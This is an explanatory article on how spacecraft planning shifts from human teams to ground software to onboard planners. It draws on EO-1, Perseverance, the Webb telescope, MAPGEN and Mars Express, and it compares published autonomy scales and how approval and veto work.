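# How spacecraft planning moves from ground teams to ground software to onboard software

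## What is a spacecraft plan, and why hand the work to a machine?

A spacecraft plan is a set of scheduled activities, such as turning toward a target, taking an image and sending the image to Earth. For most of the history of spaceflight, teams on the ground have written these plans, turned them into detailed commands and radioed the commands to the spacecraft. On some missions, software on the ground now does much of that work. On a few, software aboard the spacecraft can change the plan between contacts with Earth.

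The space agencies have tried to settle on common terms for planning through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), which writes shared data standards. In its draft standard *Mission Operations—Mission Planning and Scheduling Services* (2024), an activity is the basic unit of planning, and a large activity may contain smaller ones. A constraint limits which activities can happen and when. It may concern time, order, the spacecraft's position or pointing, or a resource, which is any quantity that activities use up or occupy, such as battery charge or free memory. A plan is a selection of activities, each tied to a time, a position or an event. CCSDS does not distinguish between planning and scheduling. Where the difference matters, planning means choosing the activities and scheduling means giving them times.

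### One image, step by step

Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) was a NASA technology satellite that flew from November 2000 to March 2017, according to eoPortal's *EO-1 (Earth Observing-1)*. From an altitude of 705 km it photographed strips of land with two main instruments, one of which, Hyperion, split the light into 220 bands. Engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and Goddard Space Flight Center described its operations in a report of 2004, Rabideau, Chien and colleagues' *Mission Operations with Autonomy*. Taking one image and getting it to Earth involved seven activities:

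1. Spin the reaction wheels up to a chosen speed.
2. Turn the spacecraft toward the target.
3. Record the image.
4. Turn back to point straight down.
5. Bring the wheels back to zero.
6. Send the image to a ground station.
7. Erase the image from the onboard recorder.

The constraints make this hard. The instrument's cover has to be open before recording starts, and the instrument has to be warm enough to give valid data without overheating. The satellite can send data to Earth, which is called the downlink, only while passing over a ground station scheduled to receive it. The recorder held 45 gigabits, or about nine scenes at the five gigabits per scene that Rabideau and colleagues give. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005), a later account, puts one observation at more than 20 gigabits, in which case the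 recorder was full after two. On either figure, a plan that takes images but never erases them stops working within a day.

A spacecraft can't carry out a plan directly. A person or program must first expand it into a command sequence, a detailed and usually time-tagged list of instructions for each device. Operators send the sequence to the spacecraft (the uplink), and its main computer stores it. According to NASA's *Onboard Systems*, many commands are set to begin when the onboard clock reaches a particular count. Some spacecraft also carry an executive, a program that starts each planned activity, checks that the conditions for it hold, and reports the result. With only a time-tagged sequence, there is much less checking and reporting, and each command goes out when the clock reaches its count.

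Low-level control operates below the plan. EO-1's attitude control software kept the satellite's pointing to within 0.03 degrees by continually adjusting the wheels, without input from a human or software planner. Chien and colleagues report that on EO-1 as JPL later modified it, the planner took tens of minutes to produce a plan and the executive worked in seconds, while the flight software below them had to respond even faster.

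Fault protection is another separate function, and it ran onboard long before planning did. This software detects dangerous conditions and responds without waiting for Earth, often by putting the spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state in which it stops normal work and waits for instructions. One common routine is the command-loss timer. Each command from Earth resets the timer to, say, a week. If it runs out, the software treats the receiver as failed and switches to backup hardware. Magellan, a Venus probe launched in 1989, kept a last-resort set of safing instructions in one kilobyte of permanent memory. The first onboard planner flew a decade later, on Deep Space 1.

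Fault protection can use very simple logic. Cancro (2010), in *APL Spacecraft Autonomy*, describes the system that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built for ACE, a solar observatory launched in 1997. It had 64 if-then rules. Each rule compared one measurement with a limit, and the software issued a command if the comparison was true enough times in a row. Planning involves weighing one observation against another and predicting things like tomorrow's battery level, and these rules did neither. The laboratory's later TIMED satellite blurred the distinction by using its 256 rules to automate some routine operations as well as to handle faults. Still, a spacecraft can have excellent fault protection and no ability to plan, and this was normal until 1999.

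### How a team planned Earth Observing-1 by hand

Until automated planning software went into regular use in 2004, people at Goddard planned EO-1's images with software that kept the schedule and flagged clashes but did not fix them. Rabideau and colleagues describe the routine in detail.

The EO-1 team chose activities weekly and wrote commands daily because orbit predictions were less accurate further ahead. A week ahead, the prediction was good enough to show which targets and ground stations the satellite would pass over, but not to point the instruments well. EO-1 circled the Earth in about 98 minutes, passing over the ground at almost seven kilometres a second, so a one-second timing error would shift the image by that distance.

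The weekly cycle began with a list of imaging requests from the US Geological Survey and a list of booked contacts with ground stations, mostly in Alaska and Svalbard. The Survey handled orders from scientists and paying customers. Flight dynamics software predicted the orbit, and an engineer worked out roughly when each target and station would come into view. Many targets came into view on each orbit, but the satellite could image only one or two. The choice depended on who had asked, whether they had paid, and whether the target was short-lived. Once a week the science and engineering teams met a Survey representative to confirm the selection and make small changes. There they also chose the downlinks, about one every two orbits, so that the recorder would not fill up.

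The mission planner then had to make the list physically possible. Each scene needed a manoeuvre command to point the instruments at the target, with values calculated from the predicted orbit, and another to point the satellite straight down afterwards. The manoeuvres used reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft one way by spinning the other way. When a wheel reverses direction, it passes through zero speed and shakes the satellite, which spoils any image in progress. So the planner added commands before each group of scenes to spin the wheels fast enough to stay clear of zero during imaging, and commands after the group to bring them back to rest.

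At this stage, the scheduling software identified any conflicts that nobody had noticed at the meeting, and the mission planner resolved them one at a time. Once the next day's schedule was free of conflicts, a second program generated the command sequence, and operators uplinked it at the next available contact. They left this as late as they reasonably could, partly to use the latest orbit prediction and partly because a sequence was hard to change once it was on board.

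Operating one small satellite took considerable work. DeHart and Sahin (2008), in *Strategies and Techniques for Automation as Implemented in EO-1 Flight Operations*, report that calculating and predicting the orbit by hand took three hours, three times a week, and that six operators did nothing except run contacts with the satellite. By 2004 the team was acquiring about 100 scenes a week, compared with a pre-launch success criterion of seven, according to Chien, Tran and colleagues (2009) in *Challenges in Representing and reasoning with spacecraft operations constraints*. In JPL's model for its own planner, a single observation involved more than 78 activities, so a week's scenes required nearly 8,000.

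The routine handled unexpected events badly. Suppose an image showed a forest fire and a scientist wanted another look. The image first had to wait for a downlink, and the ground stations then often sent the data on by tape, which took several days. After analysing the data, the scientist could request a new image at the next weekly meeting. To change the plan after that week's meeting, someone had to negotiate with the operations team and reschedule by hand. If the command sequence was already on board, the team usually judged the change not worth the risk. Even an accepted request had to wait until the satellite passed over the site again. Its orbit offered at least five daytime passes over a site every 16 days, and no planner can increase that number.

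### What ground software can fix, and what it cannot

EO-1's days of delay came from tapes, meetings and manual rescheduling, and better arrangements on the ground can shorten all of these delays. Distance added very little, because a radio signal covers 705 km in about two thousandths of a second. A ground planner can rebuild a schedule as soon as a request arrives, if the data also arrives quickly.

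The gaps between contacts are harder to remove. *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2005) reports that a satellite in an orbit like EO-1's has about eight contacts a day of roughly ten minutes each, which leaves it out of touch about 94% of the time. A response from the ground normally needs one contact to bring the image down and a later one to send new commands up. With contacts three hours apart on average, a very fast ground system might respond within several hours. Rabideau and colleagues expected analysis and replanning on board to take minutes.

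The minimum delay is much longer for a distant spacecraft. Some deep-space missions are in contact once a week or less, and signals to the outer solar system take hours each way. Faster software on Earth can't shorten the gaps between contacts or the signal travel time. But long gaps in contact don't by themselves make an onboard planner necessary. Galileo and Cassini, at Jupiter and Saturn, ran stored sequences unattended for up to 14 days, because the motion of a spacecraft in orbit is predictable enough for people to write the commands well in advance.

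Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe (2021), in *Autonomy for Space Robots*, offer a stricter test. In their view onboard autonomy is required, and not merely desirable, when three things are true together: the environment or the spacecraft changes, nobody can predict the change, and the response has to come before the next contact. A rover slipping on a steep slope meets all three conditions. So might a plume erupting from Saturn's moon Enceladus. A flood that lasts for days probably does not, at least for a satellite with eight contacts a day, and floods were among the things EO-1 went on to look for. By this test onboard planning was useful to EO-1 rather than essential, which may be part of why the satellite made a good place to try it. (JPL's onboard software completed its validation in May 2004 and then became the satellite's primary planning and control system, JPL reports.)

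Another reason to move the work is to waste less of the spacecraft's time. Between scenes, EO-1's operators returned the satellite to the same neutral state, pointing straight down with its wheels at rest. This kept the calculations simple, since every manoeuvre started from the same place, but it used up time that could have gone on images. Better ground software can recover that time. A later upgrade let EO-1 go directly from one target to the next for up to four images. Plans also include margins because the planner does not know exactly what will happen. If a heater needs between 30 and 60 seconds to warm a camera, a plan written the day before has to allow 60. Only software on the spacecraft can detect that the camera was ready after 35 seconds and start the next activity early. But an onboard planner may not do this. To save computing time, Sherwood and colleagues gave theirs fixed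 intervals, like the 60-second allowance, and accepted somewhat worse plans.

Cloud cover is a clearer reason to put software on board. A significant share of the images EO-1 sent down were worthless because clouds covered most of the scene. A ground planner learns this only after the image has taken up recorder space and downlink time. Onboard software can delete the image and request a different target.

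Staff cost, by contrast, seems to be mostly a reason to automate work on the ground. Sherwood and colleagues report the mission manager's estimate that yearly labour costs for EO-1's ground team fell from $2.5 million to $1.0 million. In *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*, a Space.com article, JPL's Steve Chien says mission costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million. The mission manager credits the onboard software and ground automation together, so the estimate doesn't separate out what was saved by moving the planner into space. DeHart and Sahin's account suggests that ground automation mattered a great deal. About 35 months after launch, when the onboard planner was only beginning its flight tests, scripts on ground computers replaced the six operators who had run contacts by hand. Similar scripts cut the three-hour orbit calculation to 30 minutes. People still designed unusual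 manoeuvres and investigated odd telemetry.

Growing fleets are another reason to automate planning. A team that needs several people per satellite cannot run dozens of satellites by adding staff in proportion, and the satellites compete for the same ground stations. Information about these conflicts is already on Earth, so a ground planner is a natural place to resolve them. GMVNSL (2021), the company leading a study funded by the European Space Agency, describes a prototype that plans for several missions and whole constellations at once.

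There is a serious case for keeping planning on the ground. Deep-space missions are rare and expensive, the situations that arise are varied, and people on Earth have more expertise and far more computing power than any spacecraft carries. Those advantages are often worth a delay of a few hours, and Cassini did very well with this approach. Nesnas and colleagues call the argument reasonable, but think it depends on two assumptions: that people can predict roughly what their commands will do, and that there is enough power, time and communication to keep them in the loop. Both could fail for a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa, which would have to dig into an untouched surface before its power ran out. The second can fail even close to Earth. Intrepid, a proposed lunar rover, would have to drive 1,800 km in four years and place its instruments hundreds of times along the way, and the mission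 study found that limited communication would force it to do most of this without waiting for Earth.

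## What are the stages, and how are they told apart?

Spacecraft planning has three main stages. At the manual stage, people choose and schedule the activities, though they may use software to predict the orbit or flag clashes, as Goddard's team did for EO-1. At the ground-software stage, planning software on Earth chooses or schedules activities, and the spacecraft receives the result. At the onboard stage, planning software on the spacecraft makes the plan or changes one it has received.

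The stages differ in whether a person or a program decides, and in whether the decision is made on Earth or in space. A robotic spacecraft has nobody aboard, so only three of the four combinations are possible. On a crewed vehicle, astronauts can also make decisions in space.

A spacecraft's planning stage depends on who or what chooses its commands, not on where they run. Pioneer 4 belongs to the manual stage because people made all its decisions before the flight. The probe then ran a predetermined program while the ground could only listen. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for future planetary missions, describes the earliest spacecraft, including probes like Pioneer 4, as fully autonomous in execution. On its account, spacecraft became less autonomous once they could receive commands, because people on Earth took over diagnosis and decisions during the flight.

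The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes engineering standards for European space projects, treats stored commands the same way. ECSS (2025) requires every command packet to identify its source, and it counts a command released by an onboard schedule as coming from the ground.

How much control people keep depends on who must approve a decision before it takes effect and who can reverse it afterwards, as well as on who makes it and where. Moving a decision into space does not always reduce the approval it needs. *Autonomous and Autonomic Systems*, by Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues, describes LOGOS, a prototype control centre at Goddard in which ten software agents did the work of human controllers. When a satellite reported a fault, one agent looked for it in a store of known faults, picked a fix and passed on the command without human approval. It had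 an analyst paged only if it ran out of fixes. This ground software needed less approval than an onboard planner whose proposals wait for an operator.

Reversal is harder to define. If onboard software deletes a cloudy image, no later command can restore it, but operators can stop the software from deleting the next one. For this second kind of control, ECSS requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on and off. In normal operation, a function the ground has switched off stays off until the ground restores it. A spacecraft may also put itself into safe mode, but people on the ground control the recovery.

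### What the published scales measure

ECSS grades how a spacecraft carries out its mission at four levels. A table of mission execution levels already appeared in ECSS (2005), an earlier edition of the standard. The current levels are:

- **E1:** The ground controls normal operations in real time. The spacecraft stores commands only for safety.
- **E2:** The spacecraft stores commands and carries out operations that the ground has planned.
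- **E3:** The spacecraft adapts by responding to events and running control procedures stored on board.
- **E4:** The spacecraft replans its own activities to meet goals.

EO-1 was at E2 while it ran daily sequences from Goddard, and it moved to E4 with its onboard planner. Data storage has two separate levels. At D1 a spacecraft can keep essential data through a failure or a loss of contact, and at D2 it can store all its data. A satellite that only follows stored commands can still reach D2.

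The E levels describe what the spacecraft can do between contacts, so they do not distinguish planning by ground teams from planning by ground software. A spacecraft stays at E2 whether its sequence came from a team in a weekly meeting or from a program that took a few seconds. The levels also do not specify whether a spacecraft that replans can act at once or must wait for permission.

*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposed a newer American scale in which approval is central. Its six levels are modelled on those for self-driving cars. At Level 0 the spacecraft can only put itself into safe mode. At Level 1 it also sends the ground its own assessment of its condition and surroundings. At Level 2 it forecasts risks and works out remedies, but an operator has to start them. At Level 3 it carries out those remedies without approval and drafts mission plans, which still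 need approval. At Level 4 it makes and executes mission plans, then reports what it did, while operators check on a regular schedule. At Level 5 it also sets the mission's parameters, reports on request, and gets only occasional oversight.

This scale divides ECSS level E4 much more finely, since a spacecraft that replans toward goals could be anywhere from Level 3 to Level 5. It is coarser at the bottom, where Level 0 covers both real-time control and stored sequences, which ECSS puts on separate levels.

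Fault protection does not fit the six levels well. A command-loss timer acts on a fault without approval, which belongs to Level 3, but the spacecraft carrying it may have none of the forecasting and planning that Level 2 requires. Engineers gave spacecraft permission to act first, as long as the rules were simple, whereas the scale puts permission last, after the abilities to assess the situation and to plan.

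Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, added a separate scale for the ground. It has the same six steps as their scale for spacecraft, but with the human operator in place of the ground. The score depends on whether a person or a program analyses the telemetry and chooses the commands. Each mission gets two scores, so an advanced control centre can operate a Level 0 satellite. This separates who decides from where the decision is made better than the ECSS levels do. Baker and Phillips prefer autonomy in space to autonomy only on the ground, because contact time is short, and think having both would be best. They suggest that the ground may still be the best place to start, since engineers can test and adjust software there more quickly. They expect their levels to be useful for public relations and for talking to lawmakers, but of little help to designers.

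A third scale was meant for designers. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked how autonomous each part of a flight management system should be. Their test case was the Orbital Space Plane, a planned crewed vehicle. They objected to the assumption, common in the work they had read, that every system should aim for complete autonomy.

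Their scale first sorts functions into four types, borrowed from the military theorist John Boyd: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing means gathering and filtering data, and orienting means interpreting it and working out the options. Each type has its own eight levels. The levels for deciding and acting matter most for planning:

| Level | Decide: who ranks the options? | Act: who carries out the choice? |
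|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human, without help | Only the human |
| 2 | The human, with the computer as a tool | The human, with the computer as a backup |
| 3 | Both, and the human's ranking takes priority | The computer, after the human approves |
| 4 | Both, and the computer's ranking takes priority | The computer, unless the human vetoes within a fixed time |
| 5 | The computer, which shows all results and its reasons | The computer, with a time for veto that depends on the situation |
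| 6 | The computer, which shows a shorter list and its reasons | The computer, which informs the human and allows an override afterwards |
| 7 | The computer, which shows a shorter list without reasons | The computer, which informs the human only when the situation requires it and allows an override |
| 8 | The computer, which shows nothing | The computer, with no human intervention |

A function can combine a high level of deciding with a low level of acting. A planner that ranks every option and explains its ranking is at Decide 5, but if it waits for approval, it is only at Act 3. Proud and colleagues warn that a 5 in one column does not have the same costs or training needs as a 5 in another.

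To choose a level, the team asked designers, programmers and operators to answer a questionnaire about each function. The answers set two limits, one for how far people would trust the function and one for how much autonomy was worth paying for. The lower limit became the design level. In the team's trial, functions used during ascent scored as more autonomous than those used in other phases, because decisions during ascent may have to be made within milliseconds. Deciding scored lowest for autonomy in every phase of flight, which the team attributed to NASA's long habit of leaving most decisions to people. The team had not yet calibrated the scores, so the results showed only which functions leaned toward more autonomy than others.

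This scale covers approval, veto and override more fully than the other two, but it leaves out whether work is done on the ground or on the spacecraft. Proud and colleagues listed that division as something to add later. NASA later created a similar tool for its Crew Exploration Vehicle, which had to dock automatically. According to *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, studies of spacecraft development often treat the division of authority between humans and computers as a main influence on cost and safety.

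The veto levels also show that the scale grew out of crewed flight. An astronaut can veto an action within ten seconds, but a Mars rover would have to wait until the next contact for a possible veto, which would waste the time the onboard planner was supposed to save. So operators of distant spacecraft mostly approve limits in advance, then change them or switch the function off after seeing the results.

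None of the three scales measures how difficult a decision is. Baker and Phillips noticed the same gap in the scales they reviewed and left complexity for later work. As a result, even the simple if-then rules on the ACE observatory rank high in the "act" column, because they issued commands without waiting for anyone.

### Adding autonomy in steps

Truszkowski and colleagues write that people on the ground operated every space mission manually until the mid-1980s. Missions then automated one task at a time, mostly to save money. In 2005, researchers who had worked on LOGOS proposed making this a deliberate method, which they called progressive autonomy.

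They proposed building the mission's software as a community of agents, programs that act on their own and exchange messages. Agents could join the community, leave it or adapt to changes in it. Some could migrate to a spacecraft when the mission needed a new capability, so even a mission already under way could gain autonomy. They wanted to limit the risk of failure while winning the confidence of managers and principal investigators, the scientists who lead missions. In their example, software for sorting spectral images would filter the data on board according to the investigator's guidance, then pack and send the selected data. They were still developing the method when they described it.

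EO-1 is a real case of autonomy arriving after launch, though with a different design. The satellite had been in orbit for more than two years when JPL and Goddard began testing new software on it. The main parts were CASPER, a planner that could run on the ground or on board, and SCL, the onboard executive. Rabideau and colleagues divided the work of operating the satellite into 15 steps and set out what would happen to each:

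| Step | Before | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process the list of possible targets | Ground team | None |
| 2. Process the ground station schedule | Ground team | None |
| 3. Predict the orbit and overflights | Ground team | None |
| 4. Set priorities among targets | People | None |
| 5. Select targets | People | CASPER on the ground |
| 6. Schedule downlinks | People | CASPER on the ground |
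| 7. Schedule manoeuvres | People | CASPER on the ground |
| 8. Schedule reaction wheel commands | People | CASPER on the ground |
| 9. Prepare the uplink | Ground team sends a command sequence | Ground team sends goals |
| 10. Load the uplink | Spacecraft stores the sequence | CASPER on board turns the goals into a plan |
| 11. Execute | Spacecraft runs the sequence | SCL runs and monitors the plan |
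| 12. Revise priorities | People | Onboard science software |
| 13. Choose replacement targets | People | Onboard science software |
| 14. Reschedule | People | CASPER on board |
| 15. Send the revised sequence | Ground team | No uplink needed |

The ground team keeps the first four steps, which supply information and preferences the planner needs. Steps 5 to 8 would move the project to the ground-software stage, but they were only a proposal for cutting costs. NASA had funded the work on steps 9 to 15.

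Loading and executing commands (steps 10 and 11) already happened on the spacecraft. At step 10, however, the spacecraft now received a request for an image and had to work out the activities and their times itself, instead of receiving a finished list. Steps 12 to 14 moved from Earth to the spacecraft. Once the spacecraft could revise its own plan, nobody had to send it a new sequence, so step 15 disappeared.

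Sending goals also let the team uplink a week's work at once, but the orbit prediction would drift during the week, and the ground would have to correct image times and pointing, presumably every day. Rabideau and colleagues considered moving the orbit software to the spacecraft, or skipping the corrections and accepting slightly worse images. Even a replacement target chosen on board depended on the ground, because CASPER used manoeuvre values that Goddard's software had calculated beforehand.

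Approval changed less than the table might suggest. The science team chose the planned observations on a web page, tested the resulting goals on testbeds, and then passed them to the operators for uplink. But when the onboard software detected a lava flow and requested another image, no one reviewed the request first. The planner checked it against the spacecraft's constraints, and the executive checked them again before sending each command.

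EO-1 did not go through the stages in the table's order, which puts ground planning before onboard planning. By January 2004, CASPER and SCL had planned and executed a full imaging sequence in orbit, from spinning up the wheels to erasing the image. The team had not yet shown that CASPER, running on the ground, could select the best set of targets or create the list of downlinks. This was largely because the project's purpose was to demonstrate flight software.

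The team did test the new software on the ground first. In July 2003 they ran it on a workstation, captured the commands it issued and added them to the day's ordinary uplink. The satellite executed them without trouble. CASPER served as a ground planner in those tests, but only to test the software, and it did not take over the team's weekly work. A mission can evidently reach the onboard stage without first automating its planning on the ground, though it would be odd to skip testing there.

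### Perseverance and Webb

A single level describes a whole mission poorly, as NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, shows. People plan its long-distance route using images from orbit and mark keep-out zones. Within those limits, the rover can find its own path around rocks and other hazards. The team expected an easy climb on Summerland Trail, a slope on the way up the rim of Jezero Crater, but the wheels slipped so much that several drives stopped early. Human planners noticed rocks on the northern side, guessed that the ground there would be firmer, and changed the route.

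Even hazard avoidance can happen at different stages, depending on how the rover is driven. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, describes several driving modes, and the team on Earth chooses among them. In one, the rover follows the path it was sent and ignores its own hazard map. In another, it checks the terrain and stops if an obstacle blocks the path. In its standard autonomous mode, it steers around the obstacle. By December 2025, the rover had covered about 32 of its 42 kilometres (75%) in the autonomous mode and 23% by following the path from Earth directly. The paper's text puts autonomous driving at over 90%, but its distances by mode don't support that figure. On its longest day, in June 2025, the rover drove 411.7 metres, all but about nine of them in the autonomous mode.

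Choosing rocks to study is another separate function. The rover's SuperCam instrument fires a laser at a rock and analyses the light to learn what the rock is made of. Each laser point covers only a millimetre or two, so a person or software has to aim it. The team normally sends commands once a sol, early in the Martian day. If the rover then drives, it ends up beside rocks that nobody on Earth has seen, often with hours left before the next commands arrive.

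A program called AEGIS uses that time. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The rover takes a stereo image of its new surroundings. The software finds edges in the image and groups them into outlines of possible rocks, then measures properties such as size, brightness, shape and distance. It discards unsuitable candidates, ranks the rest and marks the centres of one or more of the highest-ranked as targets for SuperCam. The scientists decide in advance what counts as a good target. Their default settings favour pale outcrops, since bedrock on Perseverance's route is usually lighter than the loose soil around it.

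The AEGIS software chose its first rocks for Perseverance on 18 May 2022, after a test on the rover Opportunity in 2010 and regular use on Curiosity since 2016, according to JPL's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time* (2022). By late September 2024 it had selected 170 targets. During one drive of 2.44 km over 83 sols, SuperCam measured 112 targets, of which people and AEGIS each chose 56. AEGIS sometimes picks soil when there are few rocks, and sometimes finds nothing. Once, the rover stopped on a slope with its camera tilted toward the Sun, and the software rejected every candidate. The team pointed the camera away from the west for the rest of that drive campaign.

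AEGIS chooses rocks on board without approval for each one, but the ground team decides whether to run it, where the camera should look and when SuperCam should fire. The rover's flight software independently blocks any command that would aim the instrument at the Sun or the laser at the rover. AEGIS checks for the same dangers before choosing, and by September 2024 none of its choices had triggered those blocks. The team cannot undo a laser shot, though it can change the settings or leave AEGIS out of the next plan. AEGIS selects targets but does not schedule activities. Perseverance has a separate onboard planner that can change the times of activities, so on the same sol people may choose the route while different programs choose the path, the rock and the start times.

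For the James Webb Space Telescope, teams and software on the ground choose the observations, put them in order and give each a window of permitted times. The telescope then works through the list in response to events instead of following a fixed timetable. It can begin an observation when the previous one finishes, and if it fails to lock onto a guide star, it can abandon that observation and go on to the next when the window allows. It does not add a new observation to fill the gap. In ECSS terms this is closer to E3 than to E4, because the onboard software executes the list and adjusts its timing, but the planning remains on the ground.

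These cases suggest that the stages describe individual functions and that a mission usually has functions at several stages. Spacecraft engineers have long treated autonomy this way. A study for the European Space Agency listed diagnosis, navigation, planning, command generation and data handling as separate areas of autonomy, and Proud and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to label a whole system autonomous or not. Perseverance's driving can even change stage from one drive to the next, depending on the mode used. Saying that EO-1 moved to onboard planning is therefore a convenient shorthand. Software on the satellite took over its main activity plan, but people on Earth continued to set the priorities, predict the orbit and book the ground stations.

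## What changes when ground software makes the plan?

Goddard's scheduling software could flag a clash between two EO-1 activities, but a person had to fix it. Ground planning software also tries to fix the clash. To do this, it needs a model that describes the spacecraft's activities and constraints precisely enough for the software to predict what a plan will do before anyone sends it to the spacecraft.

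### Timelines and resources

Most ground planners make this prediction with timelines. A timeline tracks one property of the spacecraft or the ground system, such as battery charge or the position of an instrument cover. It holds reported values for the past and predicted values for the future. *A Generalized Timeline Representation, Services, and Interface for Automating Space Mission Operations* (Chien, Johnston and colleagues, 2012) compares ten systems that work this way. When the software adds an activity, it recalculates the affected timelines and checks whether any value breaks a limit.

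ASPEN is a general-purpose planner that JPL adapts to each mission by writing a new model. As Rabideau, Knight and colleagues explain in *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System*, ASPEN treats a resource as either depletable or non-depletable. A depletable resource, such as recorder memory, stays used after the activity ends. An image occupies memory until a later activity erases the file. A non-depletable resource, such as electrical power, becomes free again as soon as the activity stops. ASPEN uses state variables for properties that are not quantities. Each one lists the permitted states and the changes allowed between them. For example, a device might have to go from off to warming before it can be on.

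Constraints can also link two activities. For example, a warm-up might have to end between one second and five minutes before the instrument starts. Many of these links are built into larger activities, so a request for an image expands into smaller steps in the right order. The model can also contain formulas. In EO-1's model, the recorder space needed for an image was a base amount plus a fixed rate multiplied by the imaging time.

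### Iterative repair

ASPEN's main method is iterative repair. It can start from a bare list of goals, or from yesterday's plan with a few flaws in it, and it repeats the same loop:

1. List the conflicts, meaning every place where the plan breaks a constraint or is unfinished.
2. Pick one conflict.
3. Choose a way to repair it, such as moving, adding or deleting an activity.
4. Choose the details, such as which activity to move and to what time.
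5. Make the change, recalculate the timelines and list the conflicts again.
6. Stop when no conflicts remain or the time limit runs out.

An activity that hasn't been expanded into its steps counts as a conflict, and so does a setting without a value, so the loop completes plans as well as correcting them. The software makes its choices using heuristics, or rules of thumb. With ASPEN's built-in heuristics, it usually tries moving an activity first, then adding one, and only occasionally deleting one. When it picks a new start time, it favors times that cause no new conflict. Where no heuristic applies, it chooses at random.

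In this hypothetical scenario, based on 2004 figures for EO-1, the recorder holds 45 gigabits and each scene takes five. A ground station failure has cancelled the morning's downlinks. The nine scenes already planned, the last at 12:00, will fill the recorder. A scientist requests a tenth, to be taken at 12:20. The next booked downlink is at 14:00, but another station has a free slot from 12:00 to 12:10, long enough to receive one scene.

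Moving a scene does not help. The satellite passes over each target only once that day, so a scene moved to after the 14:00 downlink would miss its target. The planner tries adding an activity instead.

| Check | Conflict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recorder would hold 50 gigabits at 12:20 | Add a downlink of one scene at 12:00, then erase that scene |
| 2 | The new downlink overlaps the recording of the ninth scene | Move the downlink to 12:02 |
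| 3 | None | Stop |

The recorder timeline now shows 45 gigabits after the ninth scene, 40 after the erasure and 45 after the tenth. The first repair caused a new conflict. This is normal, so the software checks the whole plan again after each change. Without the free slot, the planner would have to delete a scene, and people would need to have ranked the scenes by importance beforehand.

Iterative repair is fast partly because it keeps no record of what it has tried. But it may repeat a change that has already failed, and it does not search every possibility, so it may run out of time without finding a valid plan even when one exists. Rabideau and colleagues decided that a guarantee of finding one was not worth the extra computing.

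EO-1's upgraded weekly scheduler, also built on ASPEN, left repair until the end. *Timeline-Based Space Operations Scheduling with External Constraints* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2010) describes a simpler main loop. Each scene had a priority from 0 to 999 and took precedence over any number of lower-priority scenes that conflicted with it. The software grouped scenes that the satellite could image in a row, sorted the groups by the lowest priority in each, and tried to insert them one at a time. If a group broke a constraint, the software took it out again, so a low-priority tenth scene would probably have stayed out of the schedule.

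### Spirit and Opportunity

For the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, people and software built the plan together. Each rover needed a new plan every sol. The team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose what to do, build the plan, turn it into commands and send them. Scientists requested more than the rover could do, so that no energy or time went to waste. The tactical activity planner, a member of the operations team, then used a program called MAPGEN to fit the requests together.

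Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, describe how it combined an existing JPL plan editor with a constraint-based planner from NASA's Ames Research Center. The editor could simulate a plan and flag problems, but it could not fix them. The Ames planner stored many timing rules as limits on the gap between two activities:

*minimum gap ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ maximum gap*

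where t₁ and t₂ are the times of the activities. If two images of the atmosphere must be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, and the first is at 10:00, the second can be anywhere from 10:30 to 16:00. A set of such rules gives the earliest and latest permitted time for each activity, and a computer can work these out quickly even for a large plan.

The software let people edit the plan without breaking the rules. When a user dragged an activity along the schedule, the software kept it within its permitted range and shifted other activities if necessary. Some rules required the software to choose an order for two activities. The rover must not move its arm while driving, for example, so either the arm work or the drive has to come first. A user who disagreed with the software's choice could reverse it with a special move.

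Users could choose how much to leave to the software. One command planned everything at once and fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but the team rarely used it. Its plans had no structure that was easy to follow, and the tactical activity planner had to explain and defend the plan to scientists and engineers at an approval meeting. Users preferred to add a few observations at a time, or to pick one and tell the software roughly when it should happen. This gave them a similar plan that they understood.

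MAPGEN was poor at explaining why an activity would not fit in the plan. It could list constraints that could not all be met together, but the list might contain hundreds. During planning, only the developers used these lists, mainly for debugging. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to shorten them to about a tenth of their length.

ASPEN can work on a plan that still contains conflicts, whereas MAPGEN had to keep its plan consistent at every step. Chouinard, Knight and colleagues argue in *An ASPEN Application* that ASPEN's approach allows a faster response when something goes wrong during a mission. They worked on ASPEN, so they are not neutral, but their argument has some support from the experience of MAPGEN's users, who sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging a plan and could not.

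### Mars Express and Orbital Express

The European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter had a narrower problem. Its instruments filled the onboard memory at different rates, and the team had to decide which data to send during each contact before new data overwrote the old. The agency's planners and a group of Italian researchers defined the problem together, and the researchers delivered a prototype tool in 2002. Its successor, MEXAR2, became part of the mission's regular planning, according to Rabenau, Cesta and colleagues (2006) in *Using an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Perform Science Data Downlink Planning*.

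MEXAR2 models the data as a flow through a network of pipes, whose capacities represent the memory limits and the amount each contact can carry. A standard algorithm then finds the largest flow that fits. Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues (2007) report in *MEXAR2* that planners could compare alternative plans, choose the most robust one, and look several days ahead for times when the instruments would produce too much data. ESA's *MEXAR2 and RAXEM* reports that the software cut the effort of making downlink plans by 50%, and that more data was sent and was available earlier. People set the aims and chose among the resulting plans, while the software did the repetitive work.

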